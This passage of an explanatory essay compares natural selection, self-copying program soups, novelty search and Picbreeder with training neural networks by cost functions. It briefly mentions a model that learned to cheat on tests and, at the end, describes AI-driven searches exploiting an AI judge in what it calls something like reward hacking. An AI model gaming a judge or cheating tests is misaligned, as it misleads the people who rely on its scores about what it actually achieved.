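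Suppose each strategy's share grows continuously, at a percentage rate equal to its average payoff. The three rates always add up to zero, so the product of the three shares never changes. With starting shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the product is about 0.031. It would be about 0.037 if the shares were equal and zero if a strategy died out, so neither can happen. The population circles the even mixture and returns exactly to where it started. As in the two-player game from the first section, this means that no fixed function can keep rising as the population changes.

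An exact circle requires exactly balanced payoffs. If a win gained more than a loss took away, the population would spiral in towards the even mixture, and the product of the strategies' shares would rise the whole time. That product would be a function that evolution climbs, but it measures how evenly the strategies are mixed and does not measure how well anyone plays.

The best-known natural example is the side-blotched lizard of western North America, whose males have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males are aggressive, hold large territories and take mates from blue males. Yellow males resemble females and sneak matings in the orange males' territories, which are too large to guard well. Blue males watch their mates closely and keep yellow males out. Birch cites Sinervo and Lively's 1996 study of these lizards as an example of selection that favours one type after another without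 approaching an optimum. Field counts could hardly show whether a wild population returns exactly to its starting point, but the example holds as long as no colour is best in every mix of males.

### When an optimisation criterion exists

Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (1996), in *When Does Evolution Optimize?*, turned that last point into a theorem. They write fitness as ρ(X, E), the long-run growth rate of a type with traits X in an environment E. The environment includes the other members of the species, so the resident types help create it. A rare mutant can spread if its growth rate is positive in the residents' environment. If it takes over, it changes the environment, and the next mutant has to succeed in the new one.

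Evolution then maximises some function of the traits, whatever limits there are on the available traits, if and only if one can give every type a score with the following property. If a type can at least hold its own in some environment, every type with a higher score can grow there. (The condition only has to hold in environments that residents can actually produce.)

Suppose, for example, that two types compete for a single food. One needs 5 units of food in its surroundings to replace itself, and the other needs only 3. The second type multiplies until it has eaten the food down to 3 units, and the first type dies out. Evolution here maximises a score, low food need, which ranks the types in the same way at every level of food. It also minimises the amount of food left. Metz and colleagues prove that wherever evolution maximises a score of the traits, it also minimises some measure of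 the quality of the environment. They call this a *Verelendungs* principle, after the German for impoverishment. In the prisoner's dilemma, the score is the tendency to defect, and the quality of the environment is the share of cooperators.

Now suppose the types also differ in their resistance to a disease that spreads in crowds. The resistant type might win in a dense population and the frugal type in a sparse one, so there may be no single ranking. Rock-paper-scissors has no single ranking. Paper can invade a population of rock, so paper needs a higher score than rock. For the same reason, scissors needs a higher score than paper, and rock needs a higher score than scissors, but no set of scores can satisfy all three.

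How often nature meets this condition is an empirical question. In 1996, Metz and colleagues could not say which kinds of physiology meet it. The published version, *When does evolution optimize?* (2008), concludes that a pure optimisation approach works only when the feedback between organisms and their environment is particularly simple. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) summarise more recent work as showing that evolution rarely optimises, from the scale of populations to that of ecosystems.

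### Whether individuals maximise their own fitness

Biologists who study animal behaviour usually mean something else by maximisation. They assume that each animal acts as if it were trying to maximise its own fitness, given what the others do. A population of defectors meets this standard despite its low average fitness, because a lone cooperator would get 0 instead of 1.

The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to give this assumption a mathematical foundation in what he calls the Formal Darwinism project. He proves four links between changes in gene frequency and the economist's notion of an agent who picks the best option from a set. If every individual has the best available trait, selection doesn't change gene frequencies and no available alternative could spread. The converse also holds. If all individuals fall equally short of the best, gene frequencies still don't change, but a better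 variant would spread if it appeared. If individuals differ in fitness, each gene's frequency changes by its covariance with relative fitness.

The original 2002 proofs assume that there is no mutation, that all individuals face the same environment, and that fitness does not depend on social interactions or on how common each type is. In 2006 Grafen extended them to social interactions by replacing fitness with inclusive fitness. Inclusive fitness leaves out the effects of other individuals on an animal's own reproduction and adds the animal's effects on theirs, weighted by how closely they are related. If an animal gives up one offspring so that a full sibling can raise three more, its inclusive fitness rises by 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so selection favours such help.

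Birch accepts the proofs but denies that they show what behavioural ecologists need, because the absence of selection isn't the same as a stable equilibrium. At the sickle-cell equilibrium described above, about 79% of people have no copy of the allele and 1% have two, so about 80% lack the best genotype, yet the equilibrium is stable. Conversely, if everyone in a population has exactly one copy, every individual is optimal and there is no selection, but after one round of random mating a quarter of the children have no copy and a quarter have two. With the fitness values used earlier, mean fitness falls from 1 to 0.775. Birch adds that the links also hold when genes replace one another endlessly without overall improvement.

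Grafen had drawn attention to such cases himself, and Birch quotes him granting that they may "call into question the meaning and value of the links". One defence is that a mutation could eventually arise that protects against malaria without causing anaemia, and it would replace the sickle-cell allele. But Grafen can't use that defence, because his model excludes mutation, and in nature it works only if the right mutation arises before the environment changes.

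The two sides have since moved closer. In *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, Levin and Grafen (2019) accept that nobody can establish in a fully general model that inclusive fitness is maximised, but they defend the idea as a way to organise research, a position they credit to Birch. Birch doesn't deny that some traits come close to the best available, and he would like biologists to ask which conditions made that possible in each case. An eye or a wing may well have evolved through a long climb up something close to a fixed function, even though evolution as a whole has no such function.

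### How selection differs from training

Besides frequency dependence, changes in climate, predators and diseases move evolution's landscape. Lande notes that a population in a fluctuating environment still heads for the nearest peak of the current generation's landscape, as long as fitness doesn't depend on frequency and there is heritable variation. Developers choose when a language model's cost function changes, whereas organisms change their own fitness landscape through what they do, as the frugal type did when it ate the food down to 3 units.

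Training also has a target, and a falling cost shows progress towards it. Fitness gives no such reading. A population that neither grows nor shrinks replaces itself exactly, so its long-run growth rate is zero both before and after a million years of adaptation. Metz and colleagues mention a confusion that this causes in their field, where authors write that evolution maximises lifetime reproductive success and also that this number must equal 1. The way out is to say in which environment one measures it. A better-adapted type would have outgrown its ancestors in their world, but it no longer lives there. (Animals do pursue targets of their own, such as food and warmth, but those belong to brains that selection built.)

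Gradient descent usually adjusts one network, whereas selection acts on a population, which can split. A population climbing a fixed fitness function would stop at a maximum, but Birch describes models in which frequency-dependent selection leads a population to a trait value where its fitness is at a minimum. Mutants on either side do better, and the population divides into two lineages that move apart. If many birds compete for medium-sized seeds, for example, those with slightly smaller or larger beaks may both have an advantage.

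Populations also solve the credit assignment problem. The number of offspring an organism leaves is the only feedback on all its genes, much as a single grade serves for every token in a language model's answer. A harmful gene can spread for a while if the organisms carrying it happen to reproduce well for other reasons. But sexual reproduction keeps moving genes into new combinations, so over many generations a gene's success comes to reflect its average effect. Frank describes this as implicitly backpropagating reproductive success to the genes. The comparison seems loose, because backpropagation computes a separate slope for every weight, while selection relies only on the statistical association between genes and offspring across many lives. Selection is closer to the evolutionary algorithms that programmers have modelled on it, except that in those the programmer supplies the score.

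## Random programs that start copying themselves without a fitness function

Natural selection needs organisms that already reproduce. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) examines whether reproduction can begin when nobody supplies or rewards it. The researchers filled a computer's memory with random programs and let them run on one another. In many runs, programs that copied themselves appeared and took over.

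### How the experiment works

A typical run has 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 bytes. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions in BFF, the team's adaptation of a deliberately awkward programming language called Brainfuck. The computer skips all other values, so a random program contains only 2.5 instructions on average.

A running program has two heads, each pointing at one byte. Four of the instructions move a head left or right. Two add or subtract 1 at the first head, and two copy a byte from one head's position to the other's. The last two are brackets that mark the start and end of a loop, which repeats until the first head points at a zero.

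In each round, or epoch, the computer does the following:

1. It pairs programs at random and joins each pair end to end, which gives a string of 128 bytes.
2. It runs the string from the first byte until it has read 8,192 characters or reaches a bracket without a match.
3. It cuts the string in half and returns both halves to the "soup" with whatever changes the run has made.
4. It changes a few bytes at random, at a default rate of 0.024%.

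Instructions and data share the same string, so a program can overwrite both itself and its partner. One copier from these runs uses a loop that moves the write head one step left, copies a byte and moves the read head one step right. The write head works backwards from the far end of the partner, so the copy is reversed, but it matches the original because the program is a palindrome.

The team also didn't know what the copiers would look like, so they used compression to recognise them. In a random soup, all byte values are equally common, which gives an entropy of 8 bits per byte. A compression program can't shrink the soup, so the entropy minus the compressed size per byte is about zero. If the soup instead contains only copies of one program that uses 16 byte values equally often, the entropy is 4 bits per byte, because it depends only on how common each value is. But the soup compresses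 to almost nothing, so the difference is nearly 4. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call this difference "high-order entropy" and look for when it reaches 1.

They also gave each of the 8 million starting bytes a label that travels with its copies. About 3 million labels normally survive, but when a copier takes over, a few labels suddenly dominate. In one run, they used the labels to trace the first copier to epoch 2,354. Zeros, which break that copier's loop, then spread through the soup until a new family of copiers took over.

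### How often copiers appear, and why they spread

Self-copying programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. Lucky starting bytes explain few of these cases, because only three of 1,000 shorter runs, which lasted 128 epochs, had a takeover. That was long enough for a copier to spread, since a planted, hand-written one took over within 128 epochs in 22% of runs. Mutation isn't necessary, because about half of the long runs still produced a takeover with no mutation and a fixed schedule of pairings.

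Copiers become common because they turn other programs into copies of themselves, even though nothing in the procedure favours them. Suppose a soup contains one copier, which overwrites its partner with a copy of itself whenever it is first in the pair and survives unchanged when it is second. Each copier is first half the time, so while copiers are rare their number grows by about 50% per epoch. After about 30 epochs they make up half the soup. A program that doesn't copy itself stays at one copy until something overwrites it. In an essay for Nautilus, Agüera y Arcas calls this dynamic stability, meaning that a thing that makes more of itself is more likely to be around later.

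While a self-copying program spreads, its share of the soup keeps rising, so this phase passes the lenient test for a hidden cost function. But no part of the system computes that share or uses it to choose a change, and the share doesn't predict what happens once these programs fill the soup and begin to replace one another.

Self-copying programs continue to improve after they first appear. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) studied soups of programs for the Z80, a processor from 1976. The first copiers are long chains of instructions that copy two bytes at a time and fill the whole program. Copiers that use a single instruction to copy an entire block later replace them. These need only a few bytes, so a random mutation is less likely to break them. The replacement happens even when programs have no task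 to solve, though more slowly. The copiers therefore get better at surviving damage without a cost function that scores them for it.

### Whether merging matters more than mutation

In the Nautilus essay, Agüera y Arcas describes how fragments of code that happen to produce more code become common and then combine into full copiers. He considers this merging a far more important source of novelty than random mutation. His main evidence is that copiers appear without mutation. He compares the merging to the origin of complex cells, when one single-celled organism engulfed another.

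A follow-up from his own team undermines this reading of the experiment. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that tests one program at a time. It runs the program next to random bytes, runs the resulting copy next to new random bytes, and so on for five generations. A program counts as a copier if its copies reliably keep at least 48 of its 64 bytes. Testing programs individually separates the first appearance of a copier from its spread, and lets the team count how many programs each method goes through before it finds one.

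| How new programs arise | Programs tested per copier found |
|---|---|
| Running random pairs, as in the original experiment | 5 million |
| Drawing all 64 bytes at random | 29 million |
| Drawing bytes as often as BFF programs write them | 1.7 million |
| Drawing instructions half the time | 450,000 |
| The same, but counting the value 64 as an instruction | 94,000 |
| Changing 1 byte in 100, all values equally likely | 440 million |
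| Changing 1 byte in 100, half the time to an instruction or 64 | 990,000 |

(The value 64 helps because it makes it easy to place the heads exactly one program length apart.)

Random changes beat pairing only when the experimenters choose suitable byte frequencies. When all byte values are equally likely, mutating programs at about the rate that BFF programs change one another requires almost 90 times as many programs as pairing does. So running the pairs helps, probably by filling the soup with instructions. But someone who knows the language can choose better frequencies by hand, and then the search doesn't need merging.

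Knierim and colleagues also blocked merging directly by cancelling any interaction that built up fragments beyond a set limit. Copiers still appeared, with only a modest delay under most limits, but they no longer took over. Even when the team banned all copying during the search, so that programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting 1, 40% of runs found a copier within 50 million epochs.

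Agüera y Arcas, who also co-wrote the follow-up, told MIT's Poggio Lab in early 2026 that the complexity in BFF is no greater than random selection can produce. He still believes merging is the main driver of evolution in nature. That may be true, but the evidence will have to come from biology or better simulations, since Knierim and colleagues no longer consider BFF an effective model of how organisms exchange genes.

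### Whether the choice of language favours copying

One could object that the programmers had already built copying into the language. BFF has two instructions for copying a byte, and because the strings are joined, a program can copy bytes into its partner. In the team's version of Forth, another language, a single byte can copy itself into the partner, and nearly all runs produced self-copying programs within 1,000 epochs.

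SUBLEQ is at the other extreme. Its only instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is zero or less, yet in principle it can compute anything a computer can. The shortest hand-written copier took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language. Neither version produced a copier in billions of executions, although hand-written copiers often took over once planted. Random bytes match a given 25-byte string about once in 10^60 tries. Other short copiers may exist, but that rate is very far from BFF's, where one random program in 29 million is a copier.

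The Z80 is a better reply to the objection because its designers built it for ordinary computers. The set-up still makes copying easier, though. The stack, where programs store temporary values, starts at the end of the joined string, so a common storage instruction writes directly into the partner. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts evolving programs of this kind with classic cellular automata, which are grids of cells that follow a comparatively simple rule. In those automata, the pattern itself has to contain the copying machinery.

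The objection is right about how likely copiers are to appear, but a language that makes copying easy still doesn't reward a program for copying itself. The objection does weaken Agüera y Arcas's more general claim that life arises wherever there is computation, a source of noise and enough time. SUBLEQ soups have computation and noise, and if "enough time" can mean far longer than the age of the universe, we learn little from the claim.

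### From copying to a chosen skill

Two older systems start with a hand-written copier, so they don't show how copying begins. The first is Tierra, described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991). Ray wrote an 80-instruction program that copied itself and released it into a simulated computer. He didn't score programs, because he wanted them to "invent their own fitness functions", but he did set rules for their survival. Every program got slices of processing time, and when memory was about 80% full, the system began removing programs, generally the oldest first and sooner if they made errors.

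In Tierra, a single flipped bit could make a program miscalculate its own length and produce a 45-instruction offspring without any copying code. This offspring was a parasite that ran a neighbour's copying code. Programs that resisted parasites evolved, and so did "hyper-parasites", which took control of a parasite and made it copy them instead. According to the University of Delaware Messenger, the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and copied itself almost six times faster than the ancestor. This is an impressive improvement, but only in copying. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe Tierra's dynamics as interesting but limited.

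Avida, the second system, rewards programs for tasks chosen by the programmer. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) rewarded programs for performing nine logic functions by letting them run faster, twice as fast for the easiest functions and 32 times as fast for the hardest. The hardest, called EQU, compares two strings of bits and marks the positions where they agree. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations. Science Spot reports that EQU never evolved when it was the only function rewarded, so the rewards for simpler functions were essential. This kind of growth is limited because a program that performs all nine functions has no further task to gain from.

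This search differs from gradient descent even when it uses a score. In the population that Lenski and colleagues examined most closely, the mutation just before the one that produced EQU cut fitness by more than half. When they reversed that earlier mutation, EQU disappeared. A method that accepted only improvements would have rejected it.

Nils Aall Barricelli found the same pattern in the 1950s, when he simulated "organisms" made of numbers on one of the first computers. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) reviews and replicates his work. In worlds with one uniform rule, numbers joined into larger organisms that reproduced together, but evolution did not remain open-ended. Worlds with different rules in different places stayed active for longer. When Barricelli wanted organisms to develop a particular skill,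 he made those competing for the same place play a simple game and let only the winner reproduce, and their strategies improved.

Cicala and colleagues tested whether programs could start copying themselves spontaneously and also learn a task chosen by the researchers. They started with 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes each, divided them into 32 groups, and gave each group a polynomial to calculate. A program that gave the right answers for three random inputs had a 100% chance of interacting with another program, minus a small penalty for slowness, while the others had a 30% chance. Passing the test didn't copy a program, so a successful lineage also had to evolve a way to copy itself.

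Both abilities evolved, but at first they interfered with each other because the early copiers filled all 32 bytes and displaced programs that could calculate. The number of solved tasks recovered once compact copiers left room for other code. Populations that each worked on a single task in isolation solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all simple, even when partly correct answers earned a partial reward. Solutions to the harder polynomials appeared when programs from different groups occasionally interacted, so that code for an easy task could become the starting point for a harder one.

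A control version with copying built into the system solved more of the hard tasks. Programs no longer had to use bytes for copying, and the system passed on their code exactly. Leaving copying to arise spontaneously therefore made it harder to evolve a particular skill here, though it led to a wider variety of routes to each solution. The researchers still had to write the test, which resembles a cost function, although nothing computes its gradient.

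These experiments give little reason to expect that deep learning could produce the abilities developers want without cost functions, and Agüera y Arcas doesn't argue that it should drop them. He told the Poggio Lab that he had not expected next-word prediction to produce general intelligence but now believes it has. In Antikythera's *Unkneading*, part of his book *What Is Intelligence?*, he writes that brains probably don't use backpropagation but must have some other form of credit assignment. In a BFF soup, the only feedback on a piece of code is whether it gets copied or overwritten.

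## Novelty search and Picbreeder: searching without a target

Cicala and colleagues had to write a test for each skill they wanted their self-copying programs to learn. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argue that testing for a goal can stop a search from reaching it. They present an algorithm that ignores the goal and rewards whatever is new.

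### How an objective can mislead

An objective function usually scores an attempt by how close it comes to the goal. This works well if each step toward the goal also resembles it more. Lehman and Stanley give the Chinese finger trap as a counterexample. It is a woven tube that grips harder when its wearer pulls. To escape, the wearer must first push their fingers further in, which would lower a score based on how close the fingers are to being out.

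Their more practical example is a simulated robot learning to walk on two legs. If the score is the distance covered, the robot may learn to fall forward and then keep getting better at falling. A clumsy first step might cover less ground than a good fall, so the search would throw it away.

Lehman and Stanley call such an objective deceptive. They expect deception to get worse as goals become more ambitious, because nobody knows the intermediate steps to the most ambitious ones. When people do know the steps, they can reward them, as Lenski and colleagues did by giving programs credit for simple logic functions on the way to EQU. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* likewise argues that the gradient of an objective becomes less informative as the objective becomes more ambitious.

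### The algorithm

In novelty search, the programmer first chooses how to describe behaviour. For a robot in a maze, the description could be the point where it stops. The algorithm keeps an archive of behaviours that were new when they first appeared. It scores each new candidate by the average distance between its behaviour and the k most similar behaviours in the archive and the current population. The highest-scoring candidates reproduce, with mutations, and any candidate that scores above a set threshold joins the archive.

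Suppose a robot has to reach a goal 11 metres away, behind the end wall of a 10-metre corridor. Earlier robots stopped after 2, 8, 9 and 10 metres, and k is 3. One new robot stops at 9.5 metres. Its three nearest neighbours are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 metres away, so its novelty is about 0.83. Another stops at 4 metres, where the distances are 2, 4 and 5 metres, so its novelty is about 3.67. An objective function would rank the first robot higher because it is only 1.5 metres from the goal, but novelty search ranks the second higher, and that robot's descendants may find a side passage around the wall. Once three more robots have stopped at 4 metres, the next one to stop there has a novelty of zero.

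Novelty could be considered another objective, since Lehman and Stanley write that the algorithm "explicitly maximizes novelty", but its score contains no information about where the goal is. Of the four assumptions, novelty search keeps the first, because a programmer states in advance how to turn behaviour into a number. It drops the second, because the same behaviour can earn a high score early on and nothing later. It also relies on mutation and selection instead of computing a gradient.

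Novelty search does keep raising one quantity, the number of behaviours in its archive, which can never fall if the archive is permanent. This number measures how widely the search has explored. Like the mixture of strategies in rock-paper-scissors, it doesn't measure how well any individual performs.

### The maze experiment

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on simulated robots, each controlled by a small neural network. Each robot had six sensors for the distance to the nearest walls and four for the direction of the goal. Novelty search rewarded robots for finishing far from where others had finished, measured by squared distance. For comparison, a second search rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal, and a third assigned scores at random.

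All three used the same evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, which starts with very small networks and occasionally adds units and connections. The harder of the two mazes had dead ends that led towards the goal, and robots could reach the goal only by first moving well away from it.

| What the search rewarded | Easier maze, successful runs out of 40 | Harder maze, successful runs out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
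| Novelty | 40 | 39 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 3 |
| Nothing (random scores) | 21 | 4 |

(A later passage of the paper gives 4 instead of 3 for closeness to the goal.) On the harder maze, scoring by distance to the goal therefore worked no better than scoring at random. Even on the easier maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, compared with 56,000 for objective-based search. Its solutions were also smaller, with 25 connections on average instead of 67.

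Novelty search's advantage nearly vanished when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the harder maze's outer walls, which let robots wander into empty space. Novelty search solved this maze in 5 of 100 runs and objective-based search in 2 of 100, not a significant difference. In an open space, a robot can always end up somewhere new without learning anything about mazes. Lehman and Stanley point out that objective-based search did no better. That is a fair reply when choosing between the two methods, but it doesn't help anyone who needs to search a large space.

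They have a better reply to the worry about large spaces. In the enclosed maze, they replaced the robot's final position with its position at 200 moments, so each behaviour consisted of 400 numbers. Novelty search still found the goal consistently and was not significantly slower. They suggest this is because NEAT tries simple networks first, and a simple network can't produce most of the pointless variations.

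However, the choice of how to describe behaviour still matters a lot. A robot's final position determines whether it has reached the goal. When Lehman and Stanley described behaviour only by the robot's distance from the goal, the success rate fell to 11 of 40. So the description contains some of the programmer's knowledge about the task, even though the score ignores the goal. It's hard to see what the equivalent description would be for a language model, since two pieces of text can differ in endless ways, most of them uninteresting. The networks that solved the harder maze also had only about 33 connections on average, few enough that searching by random changes is still practical.

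### Picbreeder, and what happened when researchers aimed at its pictures

Picbreeder did not need a definition of novelty because people chose which pictures to breed. *Picbreeder*, by Secretan, Beato and colleagues, describes an online community where users could evolve pictures and continue evolving one another's. A user saw 15 pictures and selected one or more, and the software bred the next 15 from them. According to Stanley, in *The Picbreeder Experiment*, more than 1,000 users produced almost 10,000 pictures over seven years. Most possible pictures of this kind are meaningless blobs, but users found pictures of butterflies, cars, apples and a skull.

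Each picture comes from a small neural network called a compositional pattern-producing network. For each pixel, the network takes the pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. The network's units use different mathematical functions, such as sine waves, which produce repetition, and bell curves, which produce symmetry. NEAT changes the networks from one generation to the next.

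Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to evolve six Picbreeder pictures again, this time using each picture as a target. They used the same kind of network and the same algorithm as Picbreeder, but replaced the human user with a score for how closely a picture matched the target, pixel by pixel. They also raised the population from 15 to 150 and allowed 30,000 generations. They ran the search 20 times for each target.

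| Target | Successful runs out of 20 | Generations: original / average when aimed at | Connections: original / average when aimed at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 1 / 3,774 | 5 / 23.4 |
| Crescent | 11 | 12 / 3,500 | 7 / 26.4 |
| Eye | 1 | 12 / 4,840 | 16 / 24 |
| Warp | 0 | 5 / none | 12 / none |
| Butterfly | 0 | 90 / none | 75 / none |
| Skull | 0 | 74 / none | 57 / none |

When Woolley and Stanley supplied the right layout for the Simple picture and left only its five weights to find, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, so the score itself worked. They argue that a more accurate measure of similarity would have made the search worse, because the pictures that led to the Eye looked nothing like an eye for about seven generations. The ancestors of the Skull resembled a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and a user had picked each one because it was interesting in itself.

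The comparison is less fair than it looks, because Woolley and Stanley chose as targets pictures that people had already found. Picbreeder's users could succeed by finding any striking picture, whereas the automatic search had to find a particular one. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that even a person would find it virtually impossible to evolve the Skull again from scratch. They conclude that researchers should judge a search by whether it keeps producing interesting things. That standard is reasonable for art or basic science, but not for someone who needs a particular drug or a working bridge.

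The failure also depended on the search method. Researchers later used gradient descent to train networks to draw the Skull, and succeeded easily as long as the networks had enough connections.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

That later work is *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025), which Lehman and Stanley co-authored. It shifts the argument from whether a search reaches its target to what kind of network the search produces. Kumar and colleagues compared the network behind the Picbreeder Skull with one they trained by gradient descent to draw the same picture.

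NEAT had given the Picbreeder network an irregular web of connections, and gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts to train a network with that layout. To make the comparison possible, they rewrote the Picbreeder network as an ordinary one with about a dozen layers, adding units that only pass a value along so that it still performed exactly the same calculation. Then they gave a second network the same layers and random weights. After 100,000 steps of training to match the colour of each of the 65,536 pixels, it produced a skull that looks identical to the Picbreeder one.

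These networks are tiny. The Picbreeder Skull involves only 24 distinct patterns of activity, while a large language model has billions of weights. Their small size also makes the experiment possible. Because the only inputs are positions in the picture, researchers can draw any unit's activity as a picture, with colour showing how active the unit is at each point.

In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, most units show irregular patchworks, and the two sides match only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network handles one idea, such as the shape of half a face, in several separate places, and entangled because parts that should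 be independent affect each other. They compare this to spaghetti code, and its opposite, a "unified factored representation", to clean, modular software.

Two networks can produce identical outputs and still differ in this way. Suppose the brightness at position x should be x², so that it is 4 at both −2 and 2. One network computes w × x² everywhere, with w = 1. Another computes a × x² on the left and b × x² on the right, with a = b = 1. Changing w to 1.5 raises the brightness to 6 on both sides, so the picture stays symmetrical. Changing a to 1.5 gives 6 on the left and 4 on the right. Before the change, both networks have zero error, so a cost function that only measures error has the same value for both.

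Kumar and colleagues ran this kind of test on the real networks by changing one weight at a time and redrawing the picture. In the Picbreeder network, one weight opens the skull's mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, the changes distort the picture without any recognisable meaning. The same contrast appeared for a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the Picbreeder apple network swings only the stem, whereas in the trained version, weights that change the apple's size also change its stem.

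Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained network is well organised but spreads each feature over many units, which would hide the order when looking at single units. They recombined the units in each layer into the patterns that explain most of the variation. The result looked slightly more orderly, but still far less so than the Picbreeder network. They also changed groups of weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how features are divided among units. The Picbreeder skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained one still fell apart. Networks built from more standard units were disorganised too.

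This is good evidence that low error doesn't guarantee good internal organisation. But it rests on visual judgement, and there is no agreed measure of how fractured a network is. Kumar and colleagues chose which weight changes to show, but they published the complete set so others could check their choice.

The organisation also seems to have practical consequences. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares the same pairs of networks, which draw identical pictures, and finds that the Picbreeder networks forget less of their old knowledge while learning something new.

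### Whether the target or the gradient is to blame

Kumar and colleagues think the order of discovery matters most. Picbreeder's users found symmetry between generations 20 and 36, well before any picture looked like a skull, and later pictures inherited it. Gradient descent optimized directly for the skull, so nothing favored learning symmetry first. The researchers suspect something similar happens in language models, which are trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. A model may then develop separate shortcuts for the arithmetic in calculus problems because its general arithmetic isn't good enough yet.

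They are careful not to blame gradient descent itself. Woolley and Stanley evolved their networks without gradients, yet for the two simplest pictures, the networks evolved to match a target were two to four times larger than the originals. Their size suggests similar disorder, which points to the target as the cause.

But two papers suggest that a network trained by gradient descent towards a target can still turn out fairly well organised. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent finds well-structured solutions to Picbreeder images when the network's depth and density of connections are in the right range. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) keep the network's layout and change the cost function instead. Lehman and Stanley also co-wrote this paper.

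Sheppard and colleagues train a second network, which they call a unified factored organizer, alongside the main one. In one version, it is trained to compress each unit's activity pattern into two numbers and then reconstruct the pattern from them. A regular pattern is easier to reconstruct than a patchwork. The main network is trained to minimize its error in drawing the picture plus 0.1 times the reconstruction error, which pushes it toward regular patterns. The second network learns only from the parts it already reconstructs best, because otherwise it might adapt to the disorder instead of discouraging it.

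With this addition, gradient descent produced butterfly networks with visibly more symmetrical units, though not from every random starting point, and at the price of a slightly less accurate body. Sheppard and colleagues also tried the method on a small transformer, the type of network used for language models. It had to learn division in a number system that wraps around at 97, and saw half of the 9,312 possible problems. Such networks usually memorise the training problems quickly and work out the general rule much later, which researchers call grokking. With a standard technique that keeps weights small, the typical run took 98,000 steps to get at least 99% of the unseen problems right. The fastest version of the new method took 8,000. (Each step involves more computing, because there is a second network to train.)

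This result weakens the view that one has to abandon objectives. Kumar and colleagues had suggested that a search without a fixed target might be needed to get well-organised networks. A year and a half later, some of the same researchers got part of the way to such networks by adding a term to the cost function. They describe ordinary cost functions as underspecified, because these measure how well a network fits the data but not whether it does so in an orderly way. If they are right, the problem is what the cost function leaves out, as with the model that learned to cheat on three tests.

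### Whether large models have the same problem

Nobody has yet shown this directly. Researchers can't draw everything that a language model's units do, and they have no Picbreeder version of the model to compare it with, so Kumar and colleagues rely mainly on odd mistakes as evidence. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. In 2025, an OpenAI image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. Kumar and colleagues take these mistakes as a sign that a model handles the same idea separately in different contexts.

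Some of their evidence comes from inside the models. Researchers studying a network trained on moves in the board game Othello found that it tracked the board with a large collection of local rules, many of them specific to particular squares. A Claude model added 36 and 59 partly by combining rough estimates.

Later models don't make GPT-3's mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that better training data may have hidden the disorder without removing it, just as the trained network's skull image looks perfect despite the disorder inside the network. That is possible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test by behaviour, because mistakes count as evidence for it even though correct answers don't count against it.

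Sheppard and colleagues cite mixed evidence on how well language models organise what they learn. In one study, GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to the wording that kept the meaning the same. But several groups have found simple, regular structures inside language models for counting, colours and the days of the week. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may organise a topic well when they have seen a lot of data about it, and poorly when they haven't. The researchers have not tried their method on a large model.

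Kumar and colleagues made one prediction that is easier to check. They expected the damage to be worst at the frontiers of knowledge, where there is little data to learn from. The results of 2026 count against this, at least in mathematics, because models trained by gradient descent have resolved many problems that had no existing solution to learn from. Fracture could still help explain why models need so much more data than people, but so far that is a conjecture.

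### How much Picbreeder owed to its users

Picbreeder had no overall target, but a person made a choice at every step. Woolley and Stanley deny that its discoveries came from people steering towards what they wanted, since users who arrived with a particular picture in mind often found the site frustrating. This doesn't rule out the influence of taste, and Kumar and colleagues accept that a liking for symmetry probably led users to choose it early. The users' preferences therefore acted partly as a cost function, though one that differed from person to person and changed as they went along.

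Earle, Kumar and colleagues replaced Picbreeder's human users with AI models that can process images, to test how much the results depend on who selects the pictures (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, 2026). The project's web page, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, compares the models' collections with those produced by human users and by random selection. One measure is how much of the range of possible appearances each collection covers.

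| Who chose the pictures | Visual coverage |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.612 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5, default settings | 0.614 |
| Gemini 2.5, acting as 1,000 agents | 0.665 |
| People | 0.681 |

In its default form, the AI judge therefore barely beat chance on this measure, but a large group of agents scored close to people. The AI judges also favored peculiar pictures. In one run, all the top-rated pictures were soda can lids, each with a perfect score. The run with 1,000 agents repeatedly produced fine-grained textures that mean little to a person, much like the patterns that fool image-recognition systems. Removing the target evidently doesn't prevent something like reward hacking, because a search can still exploit the judge.

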